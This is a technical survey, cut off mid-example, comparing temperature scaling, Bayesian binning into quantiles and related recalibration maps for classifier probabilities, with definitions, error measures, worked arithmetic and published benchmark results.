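# Dirichlet calibration and Bayesian binning into quantiles compared with temperature scaling

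## What recalibration does and how it is judged

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and regular mail, or photographs into species of bird. Most modern classifiers also give each class a probability. These probabilities are often systematically wrong, for instance too close to 0 or 1, even when the top-ranked class is usually right. Recalibration corrects them after training. The practitioner compares the predicted probabilities with the labels on examples held out of the training data, then fits a function that turns the old probabilities into new ones. Temperature scaling does this by fitting a single number, Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) by averaging many histograms, and Dirichlet calibration by fitting a full matrix.

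For an input x, a classifier with k classes outputs a vector p(x) = (p₁, …, pₖ) of non-negative numbers that sum to one. A neural network first computes one real-valued score per class, the logits z₁, …, zₖ, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, suggested an explanation for why networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to one, but accuracy on new data does not rise as much.

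Weather forecasting is the standard example of calibration. If a forecaster announces an 80 per cent chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about 80 per cent of them. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single dry day is consistent with an 80 per cent chance of rain. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by the announced probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29 per cent, or 23 per cent of them, so those forecasts were about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent, or 53 per cent, so those were somewhat too low.

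Calibration matters because decision rules depend on it. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, acting only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8 minimises expected harm, but only if events with a predicted probability of 0.8 happen 80 per cent of the time.

### Three notions of calibration

With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in several ways. *Full calibration* requires that, among all inputs that receive the predicted probability vector q, the true class Y is i with frequency qᵢ, for every class i.

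P(Y = i | p(X) = q) = qᵢ, for every class i and every vector q

*Classwise calibration* takes one class at a time and ignores the rest of the vector:

P(Y = i | pᵢ(X) = s) = s, for every class i and every value s

*Confidence calibration* concerns only the class with the highest probability, and that highest probability is the classifier's confidence:

P(Y = argmax p(X) | max p(X) = c) = c, for every value c

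Guo and colleagues used this last notion. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, it requires 80 to be correct.

Full calibration implies the other two, but the reverse does not hold, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. A classifier can have the right average confidence in its top class while it overrates one class and underrates another. Classwise calibration does not guarantee confidence calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a case with 40 predictions in four groups of ten:

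| Predicted probabilities | Actual number in classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 has a predicted probability of 0.4 in the second and third rows, and it occurs there 3 + 5 = 8 times out of 20, as predicted. The same agreement holds for every other class and predicted value. But the top probability is 0.4 in the first two rows, where the top class is correct only 4 + 3 = 7 times out of 20, or 35 per cent. Grouping by class cancels the errors in individual rows, but grouping by confidence does not.

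The weaker notions remain in use because full calibration is hard to check. This requires many examples with nearly the same predicted vector, and the number of possible vectors grows rapidly with the number of classes. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, say that measuring full calibration is often impractical beyond four classes. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) treats the weaker notions as partial views of full calibration. One can merge classes into groups or look only at the few largest predictions. Confidence calibration looks only at the single largest prediction.

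### Fitting a calibration map

The ideal correction is easy to write down. It replaces each vector q by the actual class frequencies among the inputs that receive it:

μ(q) = (P(Y = 1 | p(X) = q), …, P(Y = k | p(X) = q))

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, the paper that introduced Dirichlet calibration, describe the estimation of this function as the goal of any recalibration method. Nobody knows μ, so one has to approximate it from data. The usual procedure freezes the trained classifier, runs it on a calibration set of n labelled examples, and picks from some family of functions the calibration map g with the smallest average loss:

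minimise over g: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(g(p(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is typically the log loss, defined below. For a new input x, the system outputs g(p(x)) instead of p(x). Because g takes only probabilities as input, the procedure works on any classifier, including one whose internals are inaccessible, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments. The procedure assumes, as Guo and colleagues state explicitly, that training, calibration and later data all come from the same distribution.

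Calibration sets are usually small, because the examples in them cannot be used to train the classifier. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for calibration, or 50 per class. For a collection of images of 200 bird species, they had 2,897 calibration images, fewer than 15 per species.

With so few examples, a flexible map can overfit, reproducing accidents of the calibration set. Suppose a map fits a separate value for each narrow range of scores, and ten calibration examples fall into a range where the true frequency is 0.7. The observed frequency then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), about 0.14, so a fitted value of 0.5 or 0.9 would not be surprising. With a thousand examples in the range, the standard error falls to about 0.014. An overfitted map fits the calibration set well but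 does worse on new data, possibly worse than no map at all. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, compare the problem to the trade-off between bias and variance in regression. A map that is too simple may not be able to correct the error, while one that is too complex can damage both calibration and predictive performance. The right level of complexity depends on the amount of calibration data and the kind of error.

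One method, which Silva Filho and colleagues trace to John Platt's work in 1999, partly solves the shortage of data. It splits the data into three parts, trains a classifier on two and calibrates it on the third, repeats this for each choice of the third part, and averages the three corrected predictions. This uses every example for both training and calibration, but requires training three classifiers.

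### Splitting many classes into yes/no problems

Histogram binning replaces each score by the observed frequency of the positive class in its bin. It was made for yes/no problems, and so was BBQ, which builds on it. To apply such methods to k classes, practitioners ask k separate questions of the form "class i or not?" and for each class fit a map gᵢ on the scores pᵢ alone. The k answers for a new input rarely sum to one, so a last step divides each of them by their sum:

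qᵢ = gᵢ(pᵢ) / Σⱼ gⱼ(pⱼ)

This is the one-vs-rest reduction, and dividing the outputs by their sum can undo the calibration achieved by fitting. Suppose three maps return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and class 1 occurs in 60 per cent of the cases where g₁ returns 0.6. After the division, the output is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Another input with the same 0.6 for class 1 but different values for the other classes can get a different final probability for class 1. The fitting never compares these final probabilities with the labels.

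Arad and Rosset regard this as the key weakness of the approach, and they state the condition that would justify it:

P(Y = i | p(X)) = P(Y = i | pᵢ(X))

In words, once the score for class i is known, the other scores give no further information about whether i is the true class. If this holds and each gᵢ is exact, the outputs of the gᵢ already sum to one and the division changes nothing. The condition is strong because it requires a photograph with scores of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog to have the same true chance of showing a cat as one with 0.5 for cat and the rest spread over eight other classes.

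One response is to leave the division out. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020) recommends this because the extra step "partially undoes the per-class calibration effect". But the resulting numbers no longer form a probability distribution. Arad and Rosset find that hard to reconcile with the purpose of calibration, which is to make the reported probabilities trustworthy.

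### Measures of success

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which puts predictions into bins and compares averages. For *confidence-ECE* one sorts n test predictions by confidence into M bins B₁, …, B_M, usually of equal width. In each bin one takes the gap between the share of correct predictions, acc, and the average confidence, conf, and weights it by the size of the bin:

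confidence-ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 predictions. One bin holds ten predictions with an average confidence of 0.56, but three are correct, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.26. Over all bins, the confidence-ECE is 0.21. Guo and colleagues found lower values in real networks before recalibration, typically between 0.04 and 0.10.

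*Classwise-ECE* repeats the calculation for each class's probability and averages over the k classes:

classwise-ECE = (1/k) Σᵢ Σₘ (|Bₘ,ᵢ| / n) × |freqᵢ(Bₘ,ᵢ) − meanᵢ(Bₘ,ᵢ)|

Here Bₘ,ᵢ is the m-th bin for class i, freqᵢ is the share of examples in the bin that belong to class i, and meanᵢ is the average predicted probability of class i. The same 30 predictions have a classwise-ECE of 0.18. Both measures change with the number of bins and tend to understate the error of maps that work by binning.

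The *log loss* and the *Brier score* need no bins. Each assigns a penalty to a single prediction, and one averages the penalties over the test set. With yᵢ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

log loss = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ

Brier score = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The log loss depends only on the probability of the true class and is infinite when that probability is zero. The Brier score in this form lies between 0 and 2. Both are proper scores, meaning that if the classes occur with probabilities q, no prediction has a lower expected penalty than q. This is less obvious for the log loss, because the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) receive the same penalty on an example of class 1. But if the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0.0), class 2 occurs in a fifth of cases, and the second prediction has a higher loss on those.

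### What a map can and cannot repair

A proper score measures more than calibration. Let C stand for the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction as X, so that C = μ(p(X)). The expected score then splits into two parts:

expected score = E[d(p(X), C)] + E[e(C)]

The first part is the *calibration error*, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual class frequencies given that prediction. For the Brier score, d is the squared distance between the two vectors; for the log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ Cᵢ log(Cᵢ/pᵢ). The second part is the *refinement error*, the uncertainty about the class that remains once the prediction is known. For the Brier score, e(C) is Σᵢ Cᵢ(1 − Cᵢ); for the log loss, it is the entropy, −Σᵢ Cᵢ log Cᵢ. Refinement error is zero when the prediction determines the class, and large when inputs of different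 classes receive the same vector.

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten inputs. Four receive the prediction (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), and of these, three belong to class 1 and one to class 2. The other six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and of these, one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3. The average Brier score is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement error. A perfect calibration map would change the first vector to (0.75, 0.25, 0) and the second to (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), removing the calibration error. It would also change the predicted class of the six inputs from 1 to 2, raising the number of correct predictions from four to six.

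No map can reduce the remaining 0.52, because all six inputs in the second group enter the map as the same vector and must leave it as the same vector. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that no map can lower refinement error. The refinement error of a classifier f equals the lowest expected score that any function h of its outputs can reach, min over h of Risk(h∘f). After a map g is applied, the refinement error becomes the minimum of Risk(h∘g∘f) over all h. Each h∘g is already among the functions considered in the first minimum, so the second minimum cannot be lower. If g is one-to-one, a suitable h can undo it and the two minima are equal. If g sends different vectors to the same output, as a histogram does with all scores in a bin, the refinement error can rise.

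Lowering the 0.52 requires changing the classifier or its inputs. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits the error according to which change would reduce it. A better classifier could reduce the part that comes from information discarded between the input and the score, while the rest would remain even for the best possible classifier on those inputs. In the worked case, the six inputs were of two kinds, two with true probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and four with (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the classifier gave both kinds the same vector. Losing this distinction added about 0.07 to the error. The other 0.45 comes from uncertainty that the inputs don't resolve.

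A low calibration error alone is weak evidence that a classifier is useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is fully calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Likewise, a classifier that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input has a confidence-ECE and a classwise-ECE of zero, apart from sampling error. In the worked case, that forecast is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and its Brier score is 0.64, all of it refinement error. This is better than the uncorrected classifier's 0.71 but clearly worse than the 0.52 of the recalibrated classifier, which keeps the distinction between the two groups of inputs.

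A good map, then, comes close to μ with the few examples available and preserves the classifier's distinctions. The three methods approach this differently. Guo and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the miscalibration of networks is "intrinsically low dimensional", so temperature scaling's one parameter, a common divisor for all the logits, is enough to correct it. Having only one parameter also leaves very little room for overfitting. BBQ avoids assuming any shape for the map. It sets the map's values from observed frequencies and averages over many ways of drawing the bins, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Dirichlet calibration, proposed by Kull and colleagues, addresses errors that differ from class to class. If a network overrates cats and underrates dogs, no single factor can correct both, so the map needs parameters for individual classes and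 pairs of classes.

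## The case for a single temperature

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number T, the temperature, and then applies the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. With k classes, every class gets a probability near 1/k at very high temperatures, and the top class gets nearly all of it at temperatures near zero. Temperature was already used in statistical mechanics and in knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, but Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for calibration.

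The method also works when only the probabilities are available, as Kull and colleagues point out. The logarithm of pᵢ differs from zᵢ only by a constant shared by all classes, which does not affect the softmax, so the formula becomes

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With a temperature of 2, temperature scaling changes the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). It raises each probability to the power 1/2, which gives 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316, then divides each by their sum, 1.600.

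Dividing all the logits by the same positive T preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. The map is also one-to-one, so it leaves the refinement error unchanged. With more than two classes, however, the order of different inputs by confidence can change. For example, a prediction of (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) has a higher confidence than one of (0.60, 0.40, 0), but at T = 2 the first confidence falls to 0.47 and the second only to 0.55.

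The main limitation follows from the ratio of any two corrected probabilities:

qᵢ/qⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)^(1/T)

In the example, temperature scaling reduces the ratio between the first two classes' probabilities from 3.5 to 1.87, and it would do the same for any two classes with that starting ratio. If a network gives cat and dog equal probabilities, they stay equal after temperature scaling, even if cats are twice as common as dogs among such photographs. Kull and colleagues found errors of this kind in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. After temperature scaling, the network's confidence was nearly calibrated, but the probabilities for two classes were still off, one too high and the other too low.

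### Fitting the temperature

The usual fit minimises the log loss on the calibration set. It is easiest to analyse in terms of the inverse temperature β = 1/T. An example with true class y contributes

−β z_y + log Σⱼ exp(β zⱼ)

The first term is linear in β. The second derivative of the other term is the variance of the logits when class j has probability qⱼ. A variance is never negative, so the total loss is convex. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training losses for calibrated networks, adds that the loss is strictly convex unless all the logits of an example are equal, so a search cannot get stuck in a second minimum. As a function of T itself, the loss is not convex but still has a single minimum, as Berta and colleagues note in *Rethinking Early Stopping*.

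At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives a simple condition:

Σᵢ z_{i,yᵢ} = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ

The left side is the sum of the logits of the true classes, and the right side is the sum of the expected logits under the corrected probabilities. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) derives this condition and shows that it has a unique positive solution when the true classes have higher logits, on average, than classes in general. Otherwise, the best choice is β = 0, which gives every class the same probability. Guo and colleagues reached the same equation through entropy. Among all ways of assigning probabilities that satisfy it, temperature scaling has the highest entropy, so it spreads the probability as evenly as the equation allows.

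A small two-class case shows what the fit does. Suppose ten calibration examples have logits (2, 0) and seven of them belong to class 1, while ten others have logits (4, 0) and nine of them belong to class 1. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the two-class form of the softmax, the uncorrected probabilities are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(4) = 0.98, well above the observed 0.7 and 0.9. The true-class logits sum to 7 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 50, so β must satisfy

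20 σ(2β) + 40 σ(4β) = 50

The solution is β ≈ 0.506, or T ≈ 1.98, which gives corrected probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. This removes most of the error, but some remains because the first group alone would need a temperature of 2.36 and the second would need 1.82.

The fit is also fast. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten iterations, a fraction of a second, while BBQ took roughly a thousand times as long. If the classifier gets every calibration example right, however, the loss keeps falling as β grows, so no finite β minimizes it. Berta and colleagues guard against this by mixing the result with a uniform distribution that has weight 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration examples.

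Some widely used software solved this simple problem badly. Most programs searched over T with a general-purpose optimiser, whose step sizes sometimes led to poor results. Berta and colleagues instead use bisection. The slope of the loss rises steadily with β, so a program can find where the slope is zero by repeatedly halving an interval, and thirty halvings are enough. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues report that the code Guo and colleagues released had a convergence fault. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data with more than two classes, that code raised the average log loss by 0.028, whereas the version with bisection lowered it by 0.015. The released code has since been corrected, but older comparisons that relied on the faulty version may understate how well temperature scaling works.

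### The comparison of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling against two more general maps, which they introduced in the same paper. All three extend Platt scaling, a method for two-class problems that replaces the logit z with az + b. *Matrix scaling* replaces the vector of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a k-by-k matrix and b is a vector of k offsets. *Vector scaling* requires W to be diagonal, so each class has its own multiplier and offset. Temperature scaling is the special case in which all multipliers equal 1/T and all offsets are zero. For 100 classes, temperature scaling has 1 parameter, vector scaling has 200 and matrix scaling has 10,100.

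The comparison also included three binning methods: histogram binning, BBQ and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function and learns the positions of the steps from the data. Guo and colleagues applied all three methods one-vs-rest.

The tests covered 19 network-dataset pairs, 15 with images and four with text. The image networks were mostly deep convolutional networks of the time, such as ResNets and DenseNets, along with LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998. For the image datasets other than the birds and CIFAR, the calibration sets held 4,020 images for 196 types of car, 6,000 for the digits in SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and 25,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The text calibration sets were smaller, with 2,259 documents for 20 categories of news, 1,097 for eight categories of Reuters articles, and about a thousand film reviews for each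 of two sentiment tasks.

A selection of the results follows, as confidence-ECE in per cent with 15 bins:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet 50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 4.12 |
| Cars, ResNet 50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
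| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 5.46 |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | no fit | 4.36 | 4.77 | 3.56 |
| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.98 |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.97 |

The contrast is clearest on CIFAR-100. On the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent and BBQ cut it to 5.46, while matrix scaling raised it to 25.49. On the other four networks, temperature scaling left an error of between 0.96 and 2.32 per cent and BBQ left between 3.58 and 5.77, while matrix scaling always raised the error.

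In Guo and colleagues' table, temperature scaling had the lowest error in ten of the 15 image cases, although they wrote that it outperformed all other methods on the image tasks. Vector scaling had the lowest error in two of the others, by less than a tenth of a percentage point, histogram binning in two and BBQ in one. Temperature scaling never had the lowest error on the four text tasks, though it was usually close. It had a lower error than BBQ in 17 of the 19 cases.

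The methods differ more on the paper's other measures. On the same CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling lowered the log loss from 1.50 to 1.04, while BBQ raised it slightly, to 1.55, although it had cut the confidence-ECE by two thirds. The binning methods can also change the predicted class. On the ImageNet ResNet, BBQ raised the error rate from 22 to 48 per cent. Matrix scaling raised it from 28 to 39 per cent on the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

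### Is the error one-dimensional?

A simple map may beat more general ones because the calibration error is itself simple, or because the general maps are too hard to fit. Guo and colleagues argued for both explanations.

Their evidence for the first explanation came from vector scaling, which can give each class its own multiplier. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so the result hardly differed from temperature scaling, and they called the error low-dimensional on that basis. The second explanation concerned matrix scaling, where the matrix and its offsets have 40,200 parameters for the 200 bird species, about 14 for each calibration image. On ImageNet there would be just over a million, and the fit did not converge. In their view, any map with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation.

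The failure of matrix scaling is therefore not evidence that the error is simple. A network may well systematically confuse particular pairs of classes, and a matrix fitted to 5,000 images may still be too noisy to correct this. The near-equal multipliers are better evidence, but they concern only the diagonal of the matrix. On CIFAR-10, where the matrix and offsets have 110 parameters, matrix scaling did not overfit badly. On two of the five networks it reached a lower log loss than temperature scaling, such as 0.205 against 0.210 on the 110-layer ResNet. The paper's claim about regularisation also had little support in 2017, since its tables list only one version of matrix scaling. Kull and colleagues disputed the claim two years later, using their own regularisation penalty.

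Later results fit the low-dimensional account for some networks and contradict it for others. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues refitted the original maps, without penalties, to network outputs published by Kull and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 with the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.602 and vector scaling by 0.598, so the extra 199 parameters didn't help. With LeNet the reductions were 0.134 and 0.266, so separate multipliers and offsets doubled the gain. On ImageNet, vector scaling did worse than a single temperature on both networks and slightly raised the log loss of one. Matrix scaling raised the log loss of all five CIFAR-100 networks by between 8 and 38. A single temperature thus seems to correct most of the correctable error of the deep image networks of that period, or at least most of what one can estimate from a few thousand examples.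 This is less safe to assume of classifiers in general. In *CalArena*, which also covers many tabular models, Berta and colleagues rank vector scaling above temperature scaling.

### When one temperature is exact

For some classifiers, one can calculate the right calibration map instead of estimating it. *Structured Matrix Scaling* does this for two classes whose logits follow normal distributions. Let x be the classifier's logit for the positive class. It has mean m₊ and variance s₊² among positive examples, and mean m₋ and variance s₋² among negative examples. The classes have frequencies π₊ and π₋.

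By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of the positive class, given x, are the log of π₊/π₋ plus the difference between the two log-densities. The log-density of a normal distribution is −(x − m)²/(2s²) − log s plus a constant. Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives log-odds of ax² + bx + c, where

a = 1/(2s₋²) − 1/(2s₊²)

b = m₊/s₊² − m₋/s₋²

c = log(π₊s₋ / (π₋s₊)) + m₋²/(2s₋²) − m₊²/(2s₊²)

The right map is therefore σ(ax² + bx + c), which is quadratic in the logit. The squared term vanishes only if the two variances are equal, in which case Platt scaling, which has a multiplier and an offset, is enough. Temperature scaling is enough only if c is also zero.

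Suppose the classes are equally frequent, with mean logits of 2 and −2 and a variance of 8 in both. Then a = 0, b = 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5 and c = 0, so the right map is σ(x/2), which is temperature scaling with T = 2. At a logit of 2 the classifier reports 0.88, but only 73 per cent of such inputs are positive. The logits are too spread out for the distance between the two means, and dividing them all by 2 corrects this. If the variance were 4, b would be 1 and the classifier would need no correction.

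*Rethinking Early Stopping* generalizes this case. If two equally frequent classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix and with means that mirror each other around zero, then any linear classifier that does better than chance has a temperature that removes its calibration error entirely. This holds even if training found a poor direction for separating the classes, because a poor direction affects only the refinement error.

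If both means move up by one, to 3 and −1, and the variance stays at 8, the multiplier b = 3/8 + 1/8 is still 0.5. But c = 1/16 − 9/16 = −0.5, so the right map is σ(0.5x − 0.5). Inputs with a logit of 0 have a reported probability of 0.5, but only 38 per cent of them are positive. No temperature can correct this, because 0 divided by any T is still 0. With equal variances, a single temperature is exact only if a reported probability of 0.5 is already right.

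Berta and colleagues see no reason why this should hold in practice, but there is at least a partial one. Most classifiers have their own offset, and training on the log loss adjusts it to the class frequencies. The intercept left for recalibration may therefore be small if the later data resemble the training data.

Unequal variances cause a different error. Suppose the means are again 2 and −2, but the variance is 8 for the positive class and 4 for the negative class. The log-odds are then about 0.06x² + 0.75x − 0.10. They fall as x decreases to −6 and rise again below that, because the positive class is more spread out and so becomes relatively more common at both extremes. At x = −6 the classifier predicts a probability of 0.002, but the true one is 0.09. No choice of temperature and offset can reproduce the rise below −6, though only about one in eighty inputs has a logit that low.

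Real logits are rarely normal, so the derivation is mainly a reason to test a richer map. *Quadratic scaling* fits a, b and c directly by log loss. Berta and colleagues compared it with simpler maps in 2,184 experiments, using seven kinds of model on 104 two-class tabular datasets. The average changes on test data were:

| Map | Parameters | Change in log loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
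| Temperature | 1 | −0.0142 | −0.0018 |
| Multiplier and offset | 2 | −0.0154 | −0.0026 |
| Quadratic | 3 | −0.0181 | −0.0034 |

Quadratic scaling nearly doubled the gain in Brier score. It also ranked statistically significantly ahead of each of the other methods on log loss, whereas the two-parameter map did not differ significantly from temperature scaling. With small calibration sets, the three maps performed about equally well. Part of the difference in log loss is unrelated to the shape of the map, because temperature scaling reached −0.0167 once Berta and colleagues mixed in the small uniform component described above. Only two of the seven models were neural networks, so the results provide little evidence about the deep image classifiers for which Guo and colleagues made their case. Quadratic scaling was later among the best two-class methods in *CalArena* too.

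In two-class problems, the full quadratic map has only three parameters, so the risk of overfitting is a weak argument for using just one. With k classes, the same derivation gives a map with k³ + k² + k parameters, or 1,010,100 for CIFAR-100. If all classes share a covariance matrix, the quadratic part drops out and matrix scaling is enough, but it still requires estimating 10,100 parameters from 5,000 images.

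## Bayesian binning into quantiles and the case for averaging histograms

Every calibration map in the previous section follows a formula whose parameters are fitted to the calibration set. Histogram binning uses no formula and replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin. The original version sorts the calibration examples by score and divides them into B bins with equal numbers of examples.

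Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, introduced the method to correct naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply the evidence from an example's attributes as if the attributes were independent. Attributes are usually correlated, so the same evidence is counted several times and the scores end up too close to 0 or 1, though their order is often good. The test data came from a charity deciding which past donors to write to. Each letter cost $0.68, so writing to someone expected to give $10 if they donate pays off only if the probability of a donation exceeds 0.068. For an expected $20, the threshold is 0.034. The training data covered 95,412 people, about 5 per cent of them donors. With ten bins, the share of donors in each bin was calculated from about 9,500 people, and binning significantly improved the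 naive Bayes probabilities.

The method uses the same examples to place the bin boundaries and to estimate the shares. This reuse is harmless enough that *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) could prove guarantees for the method without separate data for the boundaries. The number of bins is a bigger problem. Zadrozny and Elkan noted that it must be small to keep the variance down, but with ten bins the corrected classifier could output only ten different probabilities.

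### Why the number of bins is hard to choose

With few bins, examples with quite different true frequencies share one value. With many bins, each value rests on few examples and is noisy. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, derived an upper bound on the average squared distance between the fitted map and the ideal one. Without its constants and logarithms, it has the form

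B/n + K²/B²

where n is the size of the calibration set. The first term is the noise and the second is the loss from merging. K limits how steeply the true frequency rises as one moves through the sorted examples. If it rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the whole list, K is 1. If the whole rise takes place within a tenth of the examples, K is 10.

For n = 1,000 and K = 1, the sum is 0.045 with 5 bins, 0.020 with 10 and 0.100 with 100, and it is smallest at about 13 bins. With K = 10, the minimum moves to about 58 bins. The best number of bins grows in proportion to n^(1/3), but the constant of proportionality depends on K, which is a property of the curve that the bins are meant to estimate.

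### The BBQ algorithm

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, avoided the choice by fitting many histograms and averaging them. Their method, BBQ, starts by sorting the calibration scores and forming one equal-frequency binning for every number of bins B in the range

n^(1/3)/C ≤ B ≤ C·n^(1/3), with C = 10

For 1,000 examples this gives every binning from 1 to 100 bins. The cube root came from earlier theory on histograms with fixed-width bins. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues conjectured that it would also suit equal-frequency bins, because the two kinds behaved much alike in their experiments. The later bound by Sun and colleagues supports the cube root for equal-frequency bins, at least when the true frequency rises smoothly with the score. It is only an upper bound, so it does not rule out a better choice.

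The next step is to judge how well each binning explains the labels. Within a binning M, every bin b has an unknown rate of positives θ_b. BBQ describes what is known about θ_b before seeing the labels by a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters

α_b = (N′/B)·p_b

β_b = (N′/B)·(1 − p_b)

Here p_b is the midpoint of the bin's score interval. The prior works like adding N′/B imaginary examples to each bin, of which a share p_b is positive. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues set N′ = 2, which gives two imaginary examples across all the bins. The prior is therefore a weak assumption that the classifier's scores are already right.

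The *marginal likelihood* of a binning is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over all values that the rates could take under this prior. If bin b holds n_b examples, m_b of them positive, the integral has a closed form:

P(D | M) = Π_b [Γ(N′/B) / Γ(n_b + N′/B)] × [Γ(m_b + α_b) / Γ(α_b)] × [Γ(n_b − m_b + β_b) / Γ(β_b)]

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and the ratios reduce to products such as Γ(3 + α)/Γ(α) = α(α + 1)(α + 2).

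Suppose we forecast the labels in a bin one at a time, using the imaginary examples and the labels already seen. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities forecast for the labels that occurred. Each additional bin's rate has to be estimated from scratch, so the early forecasts in that bin are poor. A finer binning therefore scores higher only if the rates in its bins differ enough to make up for this.

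BBQ treats all binnings as equally probable beforehand, so by Bayes' theorem the weight of a binning is its share of the total marginal likelihood:

w(M) = P(D | M) / Σ_M′ P(D | M′)

For a new score s, each binning supplies the rate of the bin that contains s, with the imaginary examples included, and BBQ returns the weighted average:

g(s) = Σ_M w(M) × (m_b + α_b) / (n_b + N′/B)

The imaginary examples prevent the output from being exactly 0 or 1, which keeps the log loss finite. In fine binnings, though, the output can still be very close to 0 or 1. With 100 bins and 1,000 calibration examples, a bin around 0.5 whose ten examples all happen to be negative gets a rate of 0.001.

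An optional last step drops binnings with low scores. BBQ ranks the binnings by score and goes down the list until the gap between consecutive scores, divided by the variance of all the scores, is at most 0.001. It averages only the binnings up to that point.

### A worked example

Eight calibration examples are enough to show how the weights work. Four of the eight are positive. Separately, four have scores below 0.5 and the other four have scores above it. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only two binnings, one with a single bin and one with two bins split at 0.5.

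The single bin has midpoint 0.5, so α = β = 1, and its marginal likelihood is 4! × 4!/9! = 0.00159, wherever the positives are. With two bins the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75. The lower bin has α = 0.25 and β = 0.75, and the upper bin has the reverse. If one of the four low scores is positive and three of the four high scores are, each bin contributes

0.25 × (0.75 × 1.75 × 2.75) / 4! = 0.0376

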